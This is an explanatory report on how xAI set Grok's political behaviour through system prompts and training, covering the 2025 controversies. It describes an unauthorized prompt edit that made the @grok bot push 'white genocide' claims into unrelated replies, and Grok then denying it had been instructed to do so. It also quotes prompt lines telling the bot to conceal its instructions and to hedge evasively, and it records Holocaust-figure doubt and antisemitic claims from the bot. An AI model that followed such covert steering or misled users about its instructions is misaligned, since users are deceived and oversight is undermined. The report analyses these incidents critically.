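# Grok and xAI's rejection of political reticence

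## What political reticence is and how a developer sets it

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, an artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. xAI released it to a limited group of users that November, and it is now available on the social network X, on grok.com and in phone apps. Musk wanted an alternative to chatbots that he considered "woke", and xAI marketed Grok as a chatbot that would answer plainly where others hedged. In July 2025, xAI published an instruction for Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that are well substantiated. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, have policies that their chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude, should discuss politics without pressing a view of their own.

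xAI, the company behind Grok, merged with X in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired it in February 2026. It has since gone by the names SpaceXAI and SpaceX Super Intelligence. In this report, "xAI" refers to the company throughout, because much of the history happened under that name.

### Reticence, evasion and refusal

Political reticence is a chatbot's default of giving facts and arguments on divisive political questions without volunteering its own opinion. An "opinion" here is a verdict stated in the answer, whether or not anything like a belief underlies it. The default applies until someone with the authority to change it does so, such as a business that wants one-sided speeches for its debate-practice tool.

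Evasion means avoiding controversy by withholding or blurring an answer that the evidence supports. Whether a chatbot is being evasive or reticent depends on the question. Some political questions are empirical, and evidence can settle them. Others are value questions, which evidence alone cannot settle because the answers also depend on what one values. A chatbot that gives no verdict on a value question may have left out nothing that the user could check, but if it does the same on an empirical question with a known answer, it has withheld that answer.

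The replies in this table are made-up illustrations, not the output of Grok or any other chatbot.

| | Did fraud decide the 2020 US presidential election? | Should the United States abolish the death penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| Reticent | No. Judges rejected dozens of lawsuits, recounts and audits in contested states confirmed Joe Biden's win, and the Justice Department found no fraud on a scale that could have changed the result. Isolated cases of illegal voting did occur. | Supporters argue that some murders deserve death. Opponents argue that the state should not kill, and that courts have condemned people who later proved innocent. Research has not settled whether executions deter murder better than long prison terms. How to weigh these points depends on what you think punishment is for. |
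| Evasive | The 2020 election remains a controversial subject. Some people believe there was major fraud and others disagree, so it is best to consult a range of sources. | This is a sensitive topic with many perspectives. Whether innocent people end up on death row is itself a matter of debate. |
| Opinionated | No, and any politician who still claims otherwise is unfit for office. | Yes. No court system is accurate enough for a punishment that nobody can reverse. |

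A chatbot can state an unwelcome fact without giving up reticence. The reticent and the opinionated answers on the election both begin with the same "No", which many of Donald Trump's supporters would find offensive. The opinionated answer then adds a judgement about who is fit for office, which is a value claim. Similarly, a reticent chatbot can say that nuclear power has caused far fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal, even if this annoys anti-nuclear campaigners. A developer who objects that chatbots dodge the facts therefore has a reason to remove evasion, but needs a further argument to remove reticence.

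The evasive answer on the election is also an example of false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally well supported when the evidence favours one. False balance can also come from an honest mistake about the evidence rather than a wish to avoid an argument. Setting out both sides of the death penalty debate is not false balance, because no evidence shows that one side's values are better than the other's.

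Refusal is more open than either, because the user can see that the chatbot didn't answer. In *AI Election Policy* (2026), Princeton researchers Prem and Kshirsagar sort how AI companies handle election questions into four groups: building facts from a trusted source into the response, giving neutral information, redirecting the user elsewhere, and refusing. Redirecting or refusing can be justified. For example, vote counts change by the minute on election night, and a model that relies on old training data will get them wrong. But if a developer has its chatbot refuse a settled factual question merely to stay out of trouble, that refusal is also evasion.

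Many questions are hard to classify as either empirical or value-laden. Whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment is an empirical question, but economists still disagree about the answer. Whether a given policy is racist depends partly on a disputed definition. Two fair-minded people could classify such questions differently, and would then disagree about whether the same cautious answer was reticent or evasive.

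Direct requests for a political verdict seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of US conversations on Anthropic's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. People more often asked questions such as where a candidate stood on an issue. Claude's users may differ from Grok's, and one week is a short period, but the figures suggest that in most political conversations, how a model handles facts and arguments matters more than whether it will give a verdict.

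### The rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that more capable and widely used systems need a clear public framework. The rule closest to reticence is "Assume an objective point of view". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists it as a user-level rule in the early-2025 edition, which makes it a default that users can override. That edition also includes a rule to present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum and a guideline that no topic is off limits, apart from the document's safety restrictions, so the objectivity rule does not require a model to avoid a subject.

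OpenAI also addresses a weakness of reticence. A chatbot can push a user towards a conclusion without stating it, through its choice of facts. According to *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, in the trade publication Maginative, the rules forbid steering users by selective emphasis or omission, and they bar outside developers from passing a model off as neutral while it promotes an agenda. Maginative says the aim is an assistant that people can regard as objective and trustworthy. Prem and Kshirsagar, writing in October 2026, summarise OpenAI's policy on candidates and ballot measures as one of factual accuracy, reliability and no political bias.

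Anthropic's rule is more explicit about opinions. *Claude's Constitution*, the document around which the company trains its chatbot, asks Claude generally not to volunteer political opinions, and likens this to the restraint of most professionals who deal with the public. It also asks Claude to offer balanced information, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, make the best case for most viewpoints when a user asks, and stay accurate and comprehensive when the facts are politically sensitive. Businesses that build on Claude can change these defaults within limits.

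Anthropic gives two main reasons for Claude's reticence. It wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude, rightly, as fair. And because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. This argument from scale is a good one for value questions. A columnist with strong opinions on the death penalty competes with other columnists, whereas a popular chatbot could repeat one verdict in millions of private conversations with nobody there to rebut it. But scale also magnifies any slant in the selection of facts, and a reader who knows the speaker's opinion can at least allow for that slant. Reticence keeps a chatbot from influencing people by stating opinions but not by selecting facts, which is why both companies pair it with rules about balance.

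The constitution also distinguishes reticence from evasion. Claude may decline to share an opinion and still be honest, but it breaks the constitution's honesty norms if it gives deliberately vague or noncommittal answers to avoid controversy or placate people, which Anthropic calls "epistemic cowardice".

Neither document guarantees the behaviour it describes, because the developer still has to get the model to follow the rules. When OpenAI announced the early-2025 edition of the Model Spec, it reported that its models followed them significantly better than its best system from May 2024, but said there was still much room for improvement.

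### Four places to set political behaviour

A developer can change the training data, the fine-tuning, the system prompt and the search results the model receives. The times and costs given here are rough because they vary with the size of the model and of the change.

A developer can first influence a model's political behavior through its training data. A language model learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text, and it picks up facts, phrasing and political assumptions from that text. The developer can filter the text, give some sources more weight or add new material. Anthropic uses its constitution to produce synthetic training data, meaning text generated by a model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter*. Changing the main body of data is slow and expensive because the developer must then train a model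 on it, which for a leading model can take months and many millions of dollars. Developers seldom publish their data, so outsiders see almost nothing of these changes. The effect on any one political question is also hard to predict, because the model's answer draws on countless documents.

Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that adjusts a model that already has its general knowledge. It may take days or weeks and costs far less than training a model from scratch. In one common method, the model produces answers, people or another model score them, and training makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely. Anthropic has trained its models this way since early 2024 on character traits written in the first person, including a disposition to avoid "strong partisan stances" on complex issues where reasonable people can disagree.

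Fine-tuning can affect much more than the behaviour the developer had in mind. Anthropic's constitution gives the example of a rule always to recommend professional help when a user discusses emotional topics. A model trained to follow that rule even when it doesn't help the user might learn a general tendency to put protecting itself ahead of the user's interests. Similarly, a developer that rewarded bluntness on a few political subjects could presumably get a model that is abrasive on many subjects. People outside the company can't see a fine-tuning change directly and can only compare answers before and after it. The developer's own view is also imperfect. Anthropic has measured differences in the values its successive models express, and says its method may eventually make it possible to trace those differences to particular training decisions.

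A system prompt is text that the developer places before the user's message to direct the model's behaviour. The user normally does not see it. A model generates each word based on all the text before it, so a sentence in the system prompt can affect every answer without any change to the model itself. The size of the effect depends on the surrounding sentences and on fine-tuning, through which developers teach models to follow instructions in the system prompt. The same sentence may therefore have a large effect on one model and hardly any on its successor.

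Rewriting the system prompt is the quickest and cheapest method. An employee can do it in minutes, at almost no cost, and undo the change just as fast. This makes it easy to correct a fault or to introduce one with little testing. A developer can also use prompt and training together. *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating* (Roytburg, 2025) describes how Anthropic pursued the same political aims through both a rewritten system prompt and training.

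System prompts are also the easiest of the four to inspect, if the developer publishes them. xAI began publishing Grok's in May 2025, when it and Anthropic were among the very few major AI companies with public prompts, according to techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. In July 2025, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that xAI updated its public copies by hand, and that a line the company had just blamed for Grok's misbehaviour did not appear in the published history. A public prompt is therefore good evidence of what xAI says it told Grok, but somewhat weaker evidence of what Grok received on a given day.

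Search results enter last, while the chatbot prepares its answer. The software sends a query to a search engine and pastes the passages it returns into the model's input, next to the user's question. The developer decides when a search runs, which sources it covers and how the software ranks them. Elections are a typical use. Bernard (2026) notes in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that election questions to Claude often trigger a web search, which brings in material newer than the training data, and that OpenAI has arranged to take election results from the Associated Press.

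Developers can change search settings within hours or days, and each search adds a little to the running cost. The material Grok finds can also change without any decision by the developer. Grok can search posts on X as well as the wider web, so a surge of posts about an event could alter its answers the same day, even if the model and the prompt stay the same. Users can check the sources where the product lists them, but they cannot see how the software ranked the results or which ones it left out.

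When a chatbot's politics shift, its answers alone rarely show which of the four was responsible. If the company released a new model, rewrote the prompt and changed the search within the same few days, even a careful before-and-after comparison measures only the combined effect.

### The @grok bot, the Grok assistant and the API

Grok is the name of several products, and xAI does not give them all the same instructions. On GitHub, a code-sharing site, xAI keeps a collection of prompts for what it calls "our Grok chat assistant and the `@grok` bot on X", and a separate set of tools for outside developers.

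The @grok bot is an automated account that replies publicly in the thread when a user mentions it in a post on X. Its input includes the conversation it is joining, so provocative posts by other users can influence what it writes. The Grok assistant is the private chat product on grok.com and in the apps, and its prompt differs from the bot's. Developers use the API to build the model into their own software. The API comes without the consumer products' system prompts unless developers add them.

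Anthropic's worry about scale applies especially to the bot, whose opinions reach people who never asked for them. The differences also limit what any single test can establish. Screenshots of the bot's replies show the combined effect of the model, the bot's prompt and the surrounding thread. A researcher who gives Grok a political questionnaire through the API, with no system prompt added, mostly measures the effects of training and could miss an instruction that was shaping the bot's public replies that same day.

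## From Grok's launch to June 2025: the case against "woke" AI and the first prompt controversies

In April 2023, Musk told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that he worried ChatGPT "is being trained to be politically correct", and said he planned a rival called TruthGPT, according to Fortune (2023). xAI previewed the rival that November as Grok, a word from a Robert Heinlein novel that means to understand deeply. The company advertised its wit, its "rebellious streak" and its readiness to answer "spicy" questions that other chatbots refused.

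Some of Grok's rebelliousness was only a matter of tone. Asked for a vulgar answer about when to play Christmas music, Grok told anyone who objected to mind their own business, in much cruder words. The answer took no side on a divisive political question. Musk's political case for Grok, however, was about honesty.

### Musk's argument

In the Carlson interview, Musk said that OpenAI was "training the AI to lie". By this he meant that human feedback taught the chatbot not to say "what the data actually demands that it say", in the words of a Washington Post report that Social Media Today quotes. He also told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that "the danger of training AI to be woke – in other words, lie – is deadly". Musk did not set this out as a formal argument, but his remarks amount to one:

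1. Developers use human feedback to make chatbots politically correct, which steers them away from answers that the data support but that offend people.
2. Training a chatbot to give answers that the data do not support is training it to lie.
3. A powerful AI that lies is dangerous.
4. Developers should therefore train AI to say what is true, whomever it offends.

The first premise describes a real weakness of fine-tuning. If the people who score a model's answers mark down a true statement because they dislike it, the model learns to avoid it. There is also some evidence of a political effect. The researcher David Rozado gave 24 language models eleven political orientation tests, and most of the chatbots came out left of centre. The Decoder reports that the lean appeared in the fine-tuned models but not in the underlying ones. This fits Musk's account, but the underlying models' scores may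 not show neutrality. Those models are built to continue text rather than answer questions, and muddled answers to a questionnaire can average out near the middle.

A chatbot can also score left of centre on a political test without saying anything false, because the questions are mostly about whether it agrees with statements about what government and society should be like, and those have no factually wrong answers.

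The second premise depends on what "the data" means. Many statements in a language model's training text are wrong, and a model that repeated the most likely ones would pass on popular myths. Human feedback can correct this, for example when a scorer gives a low score to a confident answer that vaccines cause autism. Feedback trains a model to be dishonest only when it pulls the model away from the evidence, which often differs from the training text.

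The third premise is plausible. People rely on chatbots for information, and a model that has learned to deceive on one subject may deceive on others, because the effects of fine-tuning can spread. Musk also made a more ambitious claim, that an AI that wants to understand humanity is less likely to destroy it. This version is weak because curiosity does not rule out harm (biologists are curious about frogs and still dissect them), and it is not clear why removing political correctness from a chatbot would make it curious. Either way, the premise applies to lies that favor any political side, including those that favor the developer's owner.

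### Where the argument works and where it doesn't

Musk's argument is strong on empirical questions. A chatbot that blurs well-supported crime statistics because they make people uncomfortable leaves its users worse informed, and some of them will get the figures from people who want to mislead them. His complaints about rival companies also had some basis. Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) notes that Google and Meta appeared to have tried to correct for a lack of diversity. In early 2024, Google's image generator produced pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in German Second World War uniforms, which were historically false, though meant to be inoffensive.

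The best argument for caution is that errors on sensitive subjects do more harm than errors about, say, the height of a mountain. The developer should therefore demand better evidence before its chatbot makes a blunt claim about an ethnic group. But once the evidence is good, this argument gives no reason to state the finding vaguely.

The conclusion does not follow for value questions such as the death penalty, because the second premise does not apply to them. A chatbot that gives no verdict on the death penalty has not suppressed an answer that the data support, since there is none. One that gives a verdict may be more open about the leanings of its output, but it is no more truthful about the death penalty.

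Musk's defenders can reasonably reply that the "balanced" answer is a political position. *How Chatbots became Political* argues that companies aim for content that political and media institutions will consider balanced, and that the result is not at the centre of American politics. Many ideas that motivate American voters would seem unacceptable coming from an AI. A mildly left-leaning and libertarian outlook, along with left-leaning judgements about which science is settled and which sources are unreliable, feels "normal" to the people who build these systems. If that is right, the slant enters when someone decides which arguments are respectable enough to include.

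That is a serious objection to how companies practise reticence. It supports restoring the missing arguments, but it does not show that the chatbot should add its own verdict. Anyone who doubts that OpenAI can choose the arguments fairly should also doubt that xAI can choose the verdict fairly. The model also has no honest set of political opinions that would emerge if developers stopped interfering. Rozado quickly turned one OpenAI model into versions he called LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT, which suggests that a chatbot's politics are largely what its developer makes them.

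Musk needs a further argument against reticence, perhaps that users are better off with a declared opinion than with a hidden slant. With a chatbot, that would be true only if users knew whose opinion they were getting and the opinion did not change whenever an employee edited a prompt.

### A left-of-centre Grok and a link to vote.gov

The first well-known test of Grok's politics put it close to ChatGPT. xAI opened Grok to X's top tier of paying subscribers in December 2023, and its progressive answers about social justice, climate change and transgender people surprised some of them. On 8 December, Rozado posted Grok's results on the Political Compass, an online quiz of more than 60 questions that places people from left to right on economic policy and from authoritarian to libertarian on social policy. Business Insider's *Elon Musk vows to change his AI chatbot* (2023) reported that both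 chatbots landed in the left-libertarian area, and Grok appeared to be slightly further left.

Musk answered that the chart exaggerated the situation, but added that "we are taking immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral". According to Business Insider, he also said in a follow-up that the test did not seem accurate. He had a point about the test, which offers degrees of agreement and disagreement but no neutral option, so a chatbot must pick a side or refuse. The score therefore reflects Grok's forced choices, which may differ from what it would say to someone asking about tax policy. Marginal Revolution's *What is the political orientation of GROK?* (2023) also warned of many caveats about the tests, while quoting Rozado's view that Grok's answers to political questions tended "to often be left of center".

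The promise was odd because Musk had presented Grok as a system that would say what was true wherever that led. He now treated a left-of-centre score as a fault to correct, without saying which answers were false. His target, "closer to politically neutral", was a position on a political scale, and OpenAI or Anthropic could have endorsed it too.

Musk may have been right that something in the training had pushed Grok leftward. In 2026 he acknowledged that xAI had trained Grok partly on the output of OpenAI's models, a process called distillation. If this was true of the first Grok, it would help to explain why the two chatbots scored alike, but it is unclear which versions he meant. In 2025 Rozado ran four tests on newer models and found that most still leaned left, while Grok 3 was nearer the centre on average, which was the direction Musk had promised. However, Grok 3 was a new and much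 larger model, so the result cannot show which of xAI's changes moved the score or whether anyone at xAI intended the shift.

In August 2024, xAI made Grok more cautious about elections. After President Joe Biden withdrew from the race, Grok had falsely told users that the Democrats could no longer change their candidate because the ballot deadline had passed in nine states. Several secretaries of state, the officials who run elections in most US states, asked xAI to fix this. xAI then had Grok direct users to vote.gov, a government website, whenever a query used election-related terms.

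This was a step towards the practices that Grok was supposed to reject. It went beyond political reticence in the narrow sense, because xAI referred people to an official authority in response to a wrong fact rather than an unwanted opinion. The decision was sensible, and a developer committed to truth above everything else would have good reason to make it. Ballot deadlines are a matter of record, the election offices had the right answer, and a wrong answer could keep someone from voting.

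### The February 2025 instruction on sources

xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025. Within days, users found the following line in its system prompt: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Grok had been naming Musk and Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X, to some publicity.

The line instructed Grok to ignore any search result that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, regardless of the source's quality. If Grok obeyed, it would discard a careful study along with an anonymous rant and could not find out whether the claim was true. How much misinformation someone spreads depends partly on definitions, but it is largely an empirical question, so Grok was being instructed to evade it. The instruction protected Musk, and by his own standard it required Grok to lie by omission.

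Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who led its engineering, said that an employee had added the line on their own initiative and that the company's code review had missed it. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) adds that xAI described the employee as a former OpenAI worker. Nobody outside the company has been able to check this account. Even if it is accurate, one person could change what a public chatbot said about the company's owner. Users discovered the change because xAI did not hide the prompt. Willison quotes Babuschkin as saying that "users should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do".

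Around the same time, xAI also changed the prompt because Grok 3 had named Musk or Trump when users asked which living American it would execute if it could choose one. The question is almost purely about values, and xAI responded by stopping Grok from giving that answer.

Removing the February line did not bring the old answers back. The Decoder found that Grok's replies about Musk, Trump and misinformation stayed softer, and that it had become more cautious about climate change and Trump's approach to democracy. In tests that April, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or some other hidden control, but different search results or ordinary variation between answers could also have contributed. When someone asked xAI to be open about those other controls too, Babuschkin replied, "Good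 point".

An extracted prompt from that spring fits the view that the cause lay elsewhere. In *Grok (x.ai) prompt*, the GitHub user phrawzty (2025) posted what appears to be the Grok assistant's system prompt of 27 April. It contains pages of instructions on writing code and describing subscriptions, and nothing on politics. A model can garble the text it reproduces. In this one, a feature is "Houdini activated" at the press of a button, where xAI's official text, published three weeks later, has "only activated". But most of the product information closely matches the official version, so the rest of the extract is probably fairly accurate too.

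### The "white genocide" replies of May 2025

The next controversy involved the @grok bot and "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory that white South Africans, especially farmers, are the targets of an extermination campaign. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had accused the country's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people" (Philstar, 2025). About a month before the controversy, Grok had contradicted him on X, writing that no trustworthy sources supported his claim.

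At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed Grok's system prompt. That day Grok began to bring up white genocide in replies to unrelated posts. Aric Toler, a reporter at the New York Times, first documented this. One user asked about a picture of a dog and got a long answer about the murder of white farmers. Another asked Grok to confirm the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary and got a reply on the same subject that also mentioned "Kill the Boer", an anti-apartheid song. When users complained, Grok posted an apology and then returned to the subject of South Africa.

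Grok also told users that its creators had instructed it to discuss white genocide. Chatbots can make up claims about their own instructions, but CNBC got similar answers using several accounts, which makes a one-off invention less likely. The behaviour stopped within hours, and many of the replies were deleted. By the morning of Thursday, 15 May, Grok was denying that anyone had programmed it to discuss the topic.

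xAI confirmed the edit late that Thursday, after leaving reporters' questions unanswered for more than a day. Its statement, quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, said that "an unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that this violated xAI's policies and core values. Cheddar noted that the company did not say who had made the edit.

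xAI did not publish the rogue text either. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci got the bot to produce what it presented as the instruction, and The Independent printed part of it. The text told Grok to acknowledge the issue's complexity, to include this perspective "even if the query is unrelated", and to remain "skeptical of mainstream narratives that dismiss these claims". Tufekci's reading was that somebody had written a narrow answer for questions about racial violence in South Africa and had botched the opening words, so that the bot applied it to everything. This would explain why the result was so clumsy. But if the extract is accurate, the phrase about unrelated queries suggests that the author wanted the wider effect.

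Public evidence does not establish the motive for the edit. It favoured a view that Musk had promoted and Grok had recently rejected, so it could have been an employee's attempt to please him, an order from above, or a prank meant to embarrass him.

Much of the bot's output was also evasive in the sense used here. Grok wrote that "the claim of 'white genocide' in South Africa is highly debated" and cited a pressure group on one side, which is false balance rather than a blunt statement of a supposedly suppressed truth. An order to distrust mainstream accounts had made a clear answer vague.

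xAI made three promises, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* sets out:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks so that no employee could alter the prompt without review. The company already had a review process, and whoever made the edit had got around it.
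- It would set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, in case the automated systems missed them.

On 15 May, Grok also expressed doubt that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. It said the figure came from "mainstream" sources and suggested that people might have manipulated numbers for political reasons. When users challenged this, Grok attributed its answer to a "programming error" of 14 May and said that it now followed the historical consensus, but according to Futurism it still maintained that academics debated the exact figures. Historians' estimates do vary, from roughly five to six million, because the records are incomplete, but Grok's claim was misleading because this variation doesn't support the idea that anyone invented the total for political ends. French authorities later investigated Grok over Holocaust denial.

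### The first published prompts

xAI kept its first promise quickly and put four prompt files on GitHub on 16 May. The Chinese technology blogger Yunzhong Jiangshu copied them out in full in *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), whose title means "the latest complete Grok system prompts". The file for the @grok bot contains the lines that matter most here.

| Wording in the @grok bot's prompt | What it asks of the model | What could go wrong |
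|---|---|---|
| "Be balanced and neutral." | Present competing views and favour none. | On a settled empirical question, this can produce false balance. |
| "You are extremely skeptical." | Require strong evidence before accepting a claim. | The line sets no threshold, so the model may cast doubt on well-documented facts. |
| "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." | Do not accept a claim just because an official body or a large news outlet made it. | Only mainstream sources get a warning. An anonymous post on X gets none. |
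| "The results are NOT your beliefs." | Treat what a web search turned up as a lead and not as a conclusion. | The model must fall back on its training, which may be out of date or wrong. |
| "If you are unsure about the answer, express the uncertainty." | Say so when the evidence is weak. | The model may misjudge how sure it should be. |

The prompt also told the bot to stick to "truth-seeking and neutrality", but these can conflict on empirical questions. For example, a bot instructed to stay neutral between the two parties might wrongly call the result of the 2020 presidential election disputed.

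Taken literally, the instruction not to defer blindly to mainstream sources is good advice. A model that trusts a census bureau after examining its methods and finding them sound is not deferring blindly. But the bot had at most 750 characters for a reply and little means of checking a source, so in practice the easiest way to follow the instruction was to sound doubtful.

That suggests a second explanation for the Holocaust answers. The Decoder thought they might be a side effect of the rogue edit, which also demanded scepticism of mainstream narratives. But the white genocide replies stopped within hours on 14 May, and the Holocaust answers are from the 15th. xAI had said it restored the previous prompt, so the standing line on scepticism may already have been affecting Grok's answers. However, by 21 May The Decoder found Grok answering questions about both the Holocaust and South Africa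 from mainstream academic sources, apparently with that line still in place. So the line did not always produce Holocaust scepticism. The wording of the question or the search results may have made the difference, but xAI never explained why the answers differed.

The other three files differ from the bot's and from each other. The Grok assistant's file has no political instructions. The file for a button that explains X posts contains instructions to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", but also to remain objective and to prefer peer-reviewed research. "Based" is internet slang, especially popular on the right, for holding an opinion without caring who disapproves.

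The file for DeepSearch, a feature that searches the web repeatedly and writes a long report, gave the opposite instructions. Its model could make absolute statements only if it was completely sure and the topic was "absolutely not sensitive/controversial". Otherwise it should use phrases such as "research suggests", and its key points should be "diplomatic and empathetic to all sides". Hedging is honest when the evidence is uncertain, but this rule required it whenever a topic was controversial, however good the evidence. It was a clear written instruction to be evasive, although xAI had promised plain answers.

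None of the four files told Grok to volunteer political opinions, so xAI's published instructions in May 2025 were still broadly reticent on value questions. They combined this reticence with suspicion of mainstream sources in one product and excessive tact in another.

The published files were a real improvement on what most companies offered, but they showed only part of what determined a reply. The assistant's template has a slot labelled "dynamic_prompt", where xAI's software could insert text that readers of the file would not see. The bot's file covers only the last step of its work. An earlier step produced an analysis of the post, and the four files did not include the instructions for that step.

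### Musk's complaint in June 2025

In June 2025, a user on X asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent in the United States since 2016. Grok answered that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and more deadly. Musk called the answer a failure and accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". PolitiFact connects that phrase to the promise he made in the following weeks to overhaul the chatbot. Grok's answer to the question changed more than once under later prompts.

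The question is mainly empirical, but difficult. The totals depend on whether one counts deaths, injuries or incidents, which attacks count as political, and how one classifies a killer with confused beliefs. A good answer would give the figures and explain these choices, and a critic could fairly complain if Grok had left them out. Musk objected to the answer's source, but a chatbot that repeats a newspaper's correct count is also correct. On his own principle, he needed to show that the data required a different answer, and his reply cited no data.

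Musk then proposed using a new version of Grok to rewrite the whole body of human knowledge, adding what was missing and deleting errors. xAI would then retrain the model on the result. He wrote that any model trained on uncorrected data contained "far too much garbage". He also asked X users to suggest "divisive facts" for the retraining, meaning things that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". According to Axios, the suggestions included Holocaust denial and other conspiracy theories.

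Cleaning up training data and training on model-written text are both ordinary practices, and Musk was right that the raw material contains a lot of nonsense. But the plan was partly circular. Grok would have to identify errors to delete them, and Musk's complaint was that Grok relied on the wrong sources for what is true. Someone would first have to identify Grok's own errors. A call for divisive facts is a poor way to do that, because it selects claims for being offensive and relies on volunteers to have checked that they are true.

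ZME Science took a harsher view, writing that Musk apparently wanted Grok to lie. That goes beyond the evidence, since he may well have believed everything he wanted Grok to say. But his position had changed since 2023, when he accused OpenAI of stopping a chatbot from saying what followed from the data. By June 2025, he thought the data themselves needed correcting and proposed that his own company correct them.

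xAI turned first to the quicker method and rewrote the system prompt in early July. The May wording had warned Grok against automatic deference to mainstream authority and media. The new wording, as Fortune (2025) reported, told it to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased".

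## The July 2025 instruction and the antisemitic posts

On 4 July 2025, Musk wrote on X that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users should notice a difference in its answers. *‘Improved’ Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood’s ‘Jewish executives’* (Ha, 2025) notes that Musk did not say what had improved. People began testing the @grok bot to find out.

Grok's answers that weekend were blunt, but their political slant varied. On Saturday, a day after flash floods in Texas killed children at a summer camp, it blamed the deaths partly on cuts to the weather services by Trump and Musk. It gave exact percentages for the lost funding and staff and the underestimated rainfall, and added "Facts over feelings." Nobody could have established within a day that the cuts had cost lives. Another user reported that Grok said electing more Democrats "would be detrimental". According to *Users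 accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), that reply cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and recommended "needed reforms like Project 2025", Heritage's own plan for government.

The bot had also changed its answer about Jews in Hollywood. *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”* (Belanger, 2025) recounts that it used to link claims of Jewish control to antisemitic myths. Now it wrote that Jewish executives had founded and "still dominate leadership in major studios like Warner Bros., Paramount, and Disney", and that critics "substantiate" the effect of this on films. Jewish immigrants did found several early studios, but Walt and Roy Disney were not Jewish, and the bot gave no evidence that anyone's religion had changed a film's content.

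xAI published its new instructions only after the Hollywood and flood replies, at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday, 6 July, according to The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. Since the company updated its public copies by hand, the bot may have been running on the new text before anyone outside could read it. The strange use of "substantiate" in the Hollywood answer hints at this, because the new prompt relied on the same word, but a single word is thin evidence. xAI may also have made other changes that it did not publish.

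### The lines of 6 July

The additions to the public prompt included these:

- On news, statistics and subjective claims, the bot should research in depth and find "diverse sources representing all parties."
- It should "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased."
- It had "no need to repeat this to the user."
- Replies "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided that "they are well substantiated."
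- "Never mention these instructions or tools unless directly asked."

The politically-incorrect line is narrower than its reputation suggests, because it requires the model to stop avoiding certain claims but not to seek them out. It also covers only empirical matters, since it requires claims to be substantiated and evidence cannot substantiate a verdict on a value question. Read literally, the line therefore rules out evasion but leaves political reticence in place. It is the most defensible form of Musk's 2023 argument, and a developer that wanted a reticent chatbot could accept most of it.

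However, an instruction to state well-supported findings plainly would cover the same cases without the words "politically incorrect". A claim is politically incorrect because of how people react to it, not because of whether it is true, so the requirement that claims be well supported is the only safeguard against falsehoods. A language model will also have learned the phrase's associations from its training text. People use it to introduce ethnic jokes as well as awkward statistics, and "Politically Incorrect" is the name of the far-right discussion board on the website 4chan. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still predicting the next word (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025).

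xAI did not define "well substantiated". The standard could be a body of peer-reviewed research, one report from a think tank, or a dozen posts on X that all make the same complaint. A week later the company narrowed it. A copy of Grok 4's prompt, *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), requires substantiation "with empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", which is the distinction that the July 6 wording lacked.

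The line about the media went further than the May prompt, which had only instructed the bot not to trust mainstream outlets blindly. Under the July wording, it was to assume bias before reading anything. This applied only to "subjective viewpoints", so it should not have affected how the bot treated a newspaper's count of deaths in terrorist attacks. But the prompt left the model to determine what was subjective, and the model could easily misclassify a report that right-wing attacks had been deadlier. The line also did not specify the direction or size of the bias, so the prompt gave no basis for determining which way to correct or how far.

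The warning about bias applied only to media sources, so the model could take a viewpoint from the Heritage Foundation or an anonymous X account without presuming it was biased. The 13 July version extended the presumption to X users.

xAI may have meant "No need to repeat this to the user" as a note on style, because a disclaimer about the media in every reply would be tedious. But combined with the rule against mentioning the instructions, it meant that users saw a conclusion without learning that the bot had discounted some of the evidence. This undermines the best argument for an opinionated chatbot, which is that people can allow for a slant they know about. In xAI's defence, the bot could disclose the instructions to anyone who asked, and the company had put them on GitHub. But someone scrolling past a reply on X would be unlikely to ask or to look there.

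### Who checks that a claim is substantiated

The line was one of several rules. AI Central's *How Grok was Freed* reproduces the others from the record of a later edit. Under these rules, the bot should confirm facts with its search tools and "must use the browse page tool to verify all points of information" that a search returned. It should write in a "clear, direct, and formal manner" and "never berate or refuse the user". Its final reply should stay under 450 characters, down from 750 in May.

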